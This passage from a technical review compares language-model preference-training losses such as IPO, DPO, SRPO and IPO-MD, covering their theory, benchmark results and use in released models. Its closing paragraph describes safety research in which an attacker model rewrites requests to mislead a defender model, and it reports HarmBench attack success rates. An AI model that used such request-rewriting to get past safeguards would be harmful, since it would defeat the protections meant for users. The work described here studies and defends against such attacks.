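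At 7B the order is reversed, but the evidence is weak. Li did not rerun these models after the fix, so each score effectively comes from one run. These models also used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. DPO's lead of 2.5 points corresponds to 33 problems, and the limited number of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about one point. Part of the gap also came from formatting, since it shrank to 1.9 points when Li accepted correct answers in other formats.

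A second experiment compared DPO with 19 alternatives on 1.5B-parameter models, using five seeds each. IPO came fourth with 52.4%, compared with 50.7% for cDPO and 49.8% for DPO. The difference between IPO and DPO had a p-value of 0.061, above the threshold of 0.0026 after correction for 19 comparisons. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.

Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and puts the effect of the loss function at about one percentage point, but the experiment is too small to support such a firm conclusion. DPO's scores varied so much from run to run that IPO would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected threshold. The seeds are also in doubt. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same training loss under every seed, yet accuracy varied for all 20, and doesn't explain how both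 can be true.

The settings may also have favoured DPO. Li used τ = 0.1 for both methods without tuning either. In the summarisation experiment, 0.1 was the best value for DPO with sums but ten times the best value for IPO, although the best τ for mathematics could be different. Training was also short, which left little time for the overfitting that IPO is meant to prevent. Each run had about 150 weight updates if each small batch held one pair, as the listed batch size suggests.

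The two losses performed almost identically outside the trained task. On three tests of general reasoning, their average scores differed by 0.02 points at 1.5B and by 0.4 points at 7B, and both stayed close to the untrained model's scores. Li's study also has only one author and tested one model family with machine-made preferences, and Li acknowledges that human preferences could produce a different ranking. Spangher and colleagues (2025) ran a larger benchmark, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but Li notes that they used only one model size and so could not detect whether the ranking changes with size.

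### The same target for every pair

IPO's target of 1/(2τ) is the same whether the winner is slightly or far better than the loser. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, compares this target with the Bradley–Terry score difference that DPO tries to match. The two coincide when τ·h is 0.5, which corresponds to 62% of raters preferring the winner. IPO therefore strengthens the signal from closer pairs and weakens it from clearer ones. Rho credits IPO with reducing overfitting but finds a uniform target too blunt, and sometimes too cautious on informative pairs.

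Part of the answer is that IPO sets a target for each label, and a pair can have several labels. Opposing labels partly cancel, as in the earlier example with two answers. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the average target for τ·h is p − 0.5. The table compares this with DPO's target for a pair considered on its own.

| Raters who prefer the first answer | IPO's average target for τ·h | DPO's target for τ·h |
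|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 62% | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 2.94 |
| one label only | 0.50 | no finite value |

With enough labels, IPO distinguishes close pairs from clear ones, and at the same τ it moves the policy less than DPO on both. It deliberately damps clear pairs to keep h finite when raters are unanimous. Rho's objection is stronger when each pair has a single label, as in most practical datasets, because the loss then can't distinguish a 55% preference from a 95% one. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can still cancel out because a network shares its weights across all of them, but a network that memorises individual pairs loses this benefit. DPO has no advantage here, as the last row of the table shows.

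Rho's method, MADPO, uses a reward model to estimate the score difference of each pair, then gives close pairs more weight in the DPO loss and clear pairs less. On Reddit summaries with a 7B model, it beat DPO, IPO and β-DPO, a method that adjusts τ for each batch of data. β-DPO was the strongest of the three, and MADPO's net win rate against it was about 5% at ordinary sampling temperatures and 11.3% when sampling was more random. Most of the gain came from giving close pairs more weight, which suggests that IPO's fault, if it has one, is more that it uses the same target for every pair than that it emphasizes close pairs. MADPO requires an additional model, fitted under the Bradley–Terry assumption that IPO was designed to avoid. Rho also warns that too much emphasis on close pairs can lead to overfitting to noise.

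### Adoption

IPO is easy to use because it needs the same data as DPO and almost the same code. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* still offered it among more than a dozen losses, with DPO's as the default. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, included IPO in its model library, PyTorch added it in version 0.2 of its fine-tuning library torchtune, and EasyDeL, another training library, also lists it. Cerebras and PyTorch both state that they based their code on TRL, Hugging Face's training library, so these options are partly copies of one implementation. IPO is widely available, but these examples don't show how many developers choose it.

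DPO is much better established than IPO among released models. Lambert calls DPO the most prominent method for training directly on preferences, and says it caught on only after developers found suitable data and unusually low learning rates.

IPO has become a standard point of comparison in research. Li and Rho both used it as a baseline, as did Azar and his colleagues at Cohere when they tested SRPO. Theorists also study it alongside DPO. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse how wrong labels affect both losses after a limited number of training steps. This is closer to how developers train language models than the full convergence assumed in 2023.

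## Removing IPO's dependence on how the comparisons were sampled

IPO scores an answer by how often raters prefer it to answers sampled from a policy μ. If a developer samples the answers for comparison from a different model, the answer that IPO ranks first can change even if the raters' preferences don't.

*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. Raters prefer y₂ to both other answers, with probability 0.70 against y₀ and 0.75 against y₁. They prefer y₀ to y₁ with probability 0.99.

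If μ is uniform, y₂ has the highest average win rate, 0.65 against 0.60 for y₀. Now suppose that μ produces y₁ 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. Most opponents are then y₁, which y₀ almost always beats, and y₀ moves ahead with 0.81 against 0.71. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's optimal probabilities are:

| | y₀ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1, uniform μ | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
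| τ = 1, μ = (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| τ = 0.1, uniform μ | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| τ = 0.1, μ = (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

y₀ takes the lead once μ produces y₁ more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is the same for every τ, but the change is much larger when τ is low.

Choi and colleagues drew 10,000 comparisons from each μ and trained small policies on them at τ = 1. Both IPO and DPO switched from y₂ to y₀. DPO's optimum would not depend on μ if the Bradley–Terry model held, but it does not hold here because no set of scores reproduces these three probabilities.

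### Choosing a better μ

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Yurong Chen and colleagues prove that IPO ranks answers in the right order under every μ if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that when A ranks above B and B above C, raters prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. The example lacks it because y₀ beats y₁ with probability 0.99, while the higher-ranked y₂ beats y₁ with probability only 0.75.

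In voting theory, an answer that beats every other head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Without strong transitivity, for every μ there are preferences under which IPO does not rank the Condorcet winner first. For some preferences, the choice of μ can put this winner anywhere except last.

If the preferences have a Condorcet winner, however, some μ makes IPO rank it first. A μ that nearly always produces the winner is enough, since every other answer then wins less than half of its comparisons. But the developer doesn't know the winner in advance, and Chen and colleagues leave estimating a suitable μ to future work. They also show that for some consistent majority rankings, no μ makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

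Better models produce good answers more often, so sampling from them moves μ in a helpful direction, but it can also make the trained model less varied. Chen and colleagues consider Bradley–Terry preferences in which a few good answers rank above many poor ones. If the good answers are far enough apart, moving μ towards the top of the ranking widens the gaps between them.

### Retraining on the model's own answers

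Developers often repeat preference training, using answers from the latest model as new data and sometimes making that model the new reference. Chen and colleagues describe round t of this process by

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πref,ₜ(y) · exp( p(y ≻ μₜ)/τ )

A share λ of the sampled answers comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The reference for the round is a geometric mixture, which multiplies the current model's probabilities raised to the power α by the original reference's probabilities raised to the power 1−α.

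If preferences form a cycle, this process may never settle. Suppose that each of three answers beats the next with probability ½ + a, and that the original reference and the fixed source are both uniform. The policy then oscillates around the uniform one if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

With 80% majorities, a fixed reference (α = 0) and all samples from the current model (λ = 1), this happens when τ is below 0.17. If the developer replaces the reference in every round (α = 1), it happens at every τ, provided at least some samples come from the current model.

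Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences and any starting policy:

α + λ·‖P − ½‖/(2τ) < 1

Here P − ½ is the table of preference probabilities with ½ subtracted from each entry, and its norm, ‖P − ½‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the same cycle the norm is 0.52, so convergence is guaranteed when τ exceeds 0.26.

Strongly transitive preferences carry the opposite risk, that the model ends up giving the same answer almost every time. With α = 1 and strict preferences, the probability of the top answer tends to 1 for any τ. With a smaller α, the equilibrium policy is the one that a fixed reference would give with τ(1−α) in place of τ. At α = 0.9, for example, the KL penalty has a tenth of its nominal weight in the long run.

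To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model answers. They took four answers to a prompt, picked a rating criterion at random for each pair, and turned the difference in ratings into a probability. This gave 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a higher α or a higher λ/τ led to stronger oscillation in the cyclic cases and less varied policies in the transitive ones. They applied the exact formula and did not retrain a language model, so the results support the mathematics more than they predict how real training would go. Using different criteria for different pairs can itself create cycles, so the count of 118 is a poor guide to how common cycles are among real raters.

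### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach removes μ from the objective. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper that Azar co-wrote, first train a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. With enough data, this estimate doesn't depend on how often each pair was sampled, and it can represent cycles. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

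π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of p(π ≻ π′)

Here p(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. This is a game in which two players each pick a policy. Both playing π* is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching, and raters prefer no other policy's answers to those from π* more than half the time on average. In the three-answer example, π* always gives y₂. If the preferences form a cycle with equal majorities, π* gives each answer a third of the time.

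Munos and colleagues consider such mixing fairer when raters disagree. In their example, three groups of raters of nearly equal size each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent, and their combined preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each answer a probability of about one third. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward without a KL penalty selects a single answer, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one.

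With a KL penalty on both players, the game has a unique solution:

π(y) = πref(y) · exp( p(y ≻ π)/τ ) / Z

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics. This equilibrium uses IPO's formula with the policy itself in place of μ. In the three-answer example at τ = 1, it gives (0.36, 0.26, 0.39), so y₂ still ranks first.

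Because π appears on both sides, one has to approach the solution in rounds. Simple self-play, in which the policy trains against its current self, can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing that many language models would be impractical. In the Nash-MD algorithm (MD stands for mirror descent), the opponent is a mixture m of the current and reference policies:

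m(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · πref(y)^(ητ)

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ m(y) · exp( η·p(y ≻ m) )

The first line pulls the policy back towards the reference, and the second raises the probability of answers that beat the mixture. With a step size η that shrinks over time, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) after T rounds. This bound is weak when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, 10,000 exact rounds would only guarantee a divergence below 12.5. Training a neural network also replaces the exact rounds with approximate gradient steps.

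In the experiments, a 770-million-parameter model learned to write summaries, and PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, judged them. The best version of Nash-MD gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the mixture. PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to those of an RLHF model 60% of the time and to those of a model trained by self-play 59% of the time. It preferred them 84% of the time to those of a model trained only to beat the fixed reference policy. This last result is the most relevant to IPO, which also trains against a fixed opponent.

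Munos and colleagues say they were not trying to show that one method was superior. They tuned the settings only lightly, and RLHF used a separate reward model. That model agreed with human raters 76% of the time, compared with 78% for the preference model.

### IPO-MD

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, connected this game to IPO. The team included all six of Azar's co-authors on the 2023 paper but not Azar, who had moved to Cohere.

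The first step was online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to pairs of answers sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model. Because the policy being trained also supplies the answers, training settles exactly at the equilibrium of the penalised game. The average update matches that of self-play, up to a constant factor. Online DPO does not generally share this equilibrium; with two possible answers, it does so only when raters are evenly split.

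IPO-MD samples both answers from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for its opponent. If w is the reference policy's weight, w = 0 gives online IPO and w = 1 trains only on the reference policy's answers. For any given w, IPO-MD and the neural-network version of Nash-MD have the same fixed point, which differs slightly from the original equilibrium unless w = 0. Mixing the policy at that fixed point with the reference in the same proportions gives the equilibrium for a penalty weight of τ/(1−w), which is 14% higher than τ when w = 0.125.

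The two algorithms reach this point differently. Nash-MD adjusts the probability of one answer in each pair, while IPO-MD adjusts both, which can make its updates less noisy. Sampling whole answers from the mixture is difficult, so in practice both algorithms approximate it by mixing the two models' predictions one token at a time.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of all the methods on news summaries, again with a 770-million-parameter model and PaLM 2 as the judge. SLiC is a variant of DPO with a hinge loss, which is zero once the gap between the two answers is large enough.

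| Summaries preferred to those of | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 61% | 60% |
| Nash-MD | 62% | 61% |
| Online SLiC | 61% | 59% |
| RLHF | 79% | 78% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were indistinguishable, so the mixture brought no measurable benefit here. Their lead over RLHF is probably overstated, because Calandriello and colleagues fixed one RLHF model in advance and then chose every other method's settings and stopping point by how well it did against that model. The comparisons with DPO, SLiC and Nash-MD are fairer because they all went through the same selection. The evidence comes from one small model and one task. Unlike offline IPO, both new methods need a preference model and fresh answers throughout training.

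### SRPO

Azar is the last author of the paper by Choi and colleagues that contains the three-answer example. Their method, Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO), removes μ from the solution but still trains on a fixed set of comparisons. It teaches one language model two tasks: to answer a prompt, and to improve an answer that it finds in the prompt. Write π for the first policy and π† for the second. The objective is

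min over π, max over π† of E[ p(y′ ≻ y) ] − τ·KL(π†‖πref) + τ·KL(π‖πref)

where y comes from π, and π† sees y and writes y′. The improver tries to produce something that raters prefer to y. The answering policy tries to leave it little room to do so. For a given y, the best improver is

π†(y′|y) = πref(y′|y) · exp( p(y′ ≻ y)/τ ) / Z(y)

Z(y) is large when the reference policy has a good chance of producing something better than y. Substituting this improver into the objective gives the best answering policy, π(y) ∝ πref(y)/Z(y), which, like the improver's formula, does not contain μ. This policy favours answers that are hard to improve.

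IPO assigns each answer a single number, and these numbers generally can't satisfy the targets of all pairs at once. The squared loss finds a compromise, and μ determines how much each pair counts in it. SRPO's improver has a separate probability for y′ after every possible y, so it can meet every pair's target exactly. When it does, how often each pair appears in the data no longer matters. This argument requires μ to cover all the relevant pairs and the model to be flexible enough to fit them. A finite dataset and a real network meet these conditions only partly, and even in the small example SRPO's learned probabilities differed slightly between the two datasets.

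The training loss has two parts. Let R(y) be log[π(y)/πref(y)], and define R†(y′|y) in the same way for the improver. For each comparison, one part moves the quantity

R†(y₊|y₋) − R†(y₋|y₊) + R(y₊) − R(y₋)

towards 1/τ. The other part is the IPO loss for the improver, with one of the two compared answers in its prompt and the usual target of 1/(2τ). In the paper's formula for unlimited data, the terms for π have the wrong sign, but the version for actual comparisons is correct.

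In the three-answer example, SRPO's exact solution at τ = 1 is (0.36, 0.26, 0.39) for both choices of μ, which matches the Nash solution to two decimals. But SRPO still depends on the reference policy, because Z(y) is an average over that policy's answers. If the reference policy is (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) and the reference improver ignores the answer it is given, SRPO gives y₀ a higher probability than y₂ at τ = 1, as IPO does with the skewed μ. At τ = 0.1, SRPO gives y₂ 81%, whereas IPO with the skewed μ still favors y₀. Developers often collect comparisons from the reference model or a closely related model, so SRPO's advantage over IPO depends on τ being low enough.

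Choi and colleagues trained a 7B-parameter LLaMA model on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on XSum, a set of news articles. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. After five rounds of revision, SRPO's summaries won 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more than DPO's. The difference was smaller on Reddit posts. Revision did not help DPO or IPO, but neither method had trained the model to revise.

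This comparison favours SRPO in several ways:

- Five revisions mean that the model writes six summaries to deliver one. Choi and colleagues did not test what DPO or IPO could do with the same computing budget, for example by choosing the best of six attempts.
- They tuned IPO only lightly, taking settings from a range that worked, though they report that its performance hardly depended on them.
- One of the printed examples suggests a mix-up. For an article about items removed from graves in Wales, SRPO's summary fits, but those of both DPO and IPO describe a former politician's speeding points. Two models are unlikely to invent the same wrong story, so the baselines may have received a different article. The paper doesn't comment on this, and it's unclear whether the scores were affected.

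A second experiment used 64,000 comparisons of answers from various chatbots and tuned all the methods. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. SRPO won 56% of the time after one revision, 6 points more than DPO and IPO, and further revisions made all the models worse. Directly against IPO, SRPO won 57.5% of the time after one revision but only 51.1% without revision, a lead within the margin of error for 500 prompts.

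The ability to revise therefore explains most of the measured gain. In the summary experiments, training with the improver's loss alone came close to the best results, while training with the other part of the loss alone did not. Neither test with language models varied μ. The XSum test used a different kind of text, but all the models had learned from the same comparisons. The three-answer example is therefore still the only direct evidence for robustness to μ.

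### Use in Cohere's models and in safety training

Cohere used SRPO twice in training Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for business customers. According to Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the company tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO when it taught the model to follow instructions, and SRPO did best across its evaluation tasks. Cohere then built six specialist models from the resulting model and later merged them. It used SRPO again in the final polishing stage, alternating it with online reinforcement learning and averaging log-likelihoods over tokens, as Grinsztajn and colleagues had proposed.

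Cohere describes this ranking without giving scores for the four methods, so readers can't tell how much SRPO contributed. Cohere still chose IPO for its specialist safety model, after finding that IPO and DPO performed similarly. It used IPO to make the model more helpful and supervised examples to make it safer.

IPO-MD has also been used in safety training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two models together. An attacker rewrites requests to mislead a defender, which learns to answer harmless requests and to respond to harmful ones with safe information on a related subject. They sample from a moving average of each model's recent weights instead of the mixture with the reference policy. With IPO-MD, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 31.6% to 4.7%. A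 DPO version also reached 4.7% with the same sampling, but only 19.9% when it sampled from the latest models, so in this experiment the source of the answers mattered far more than the choice of loss.
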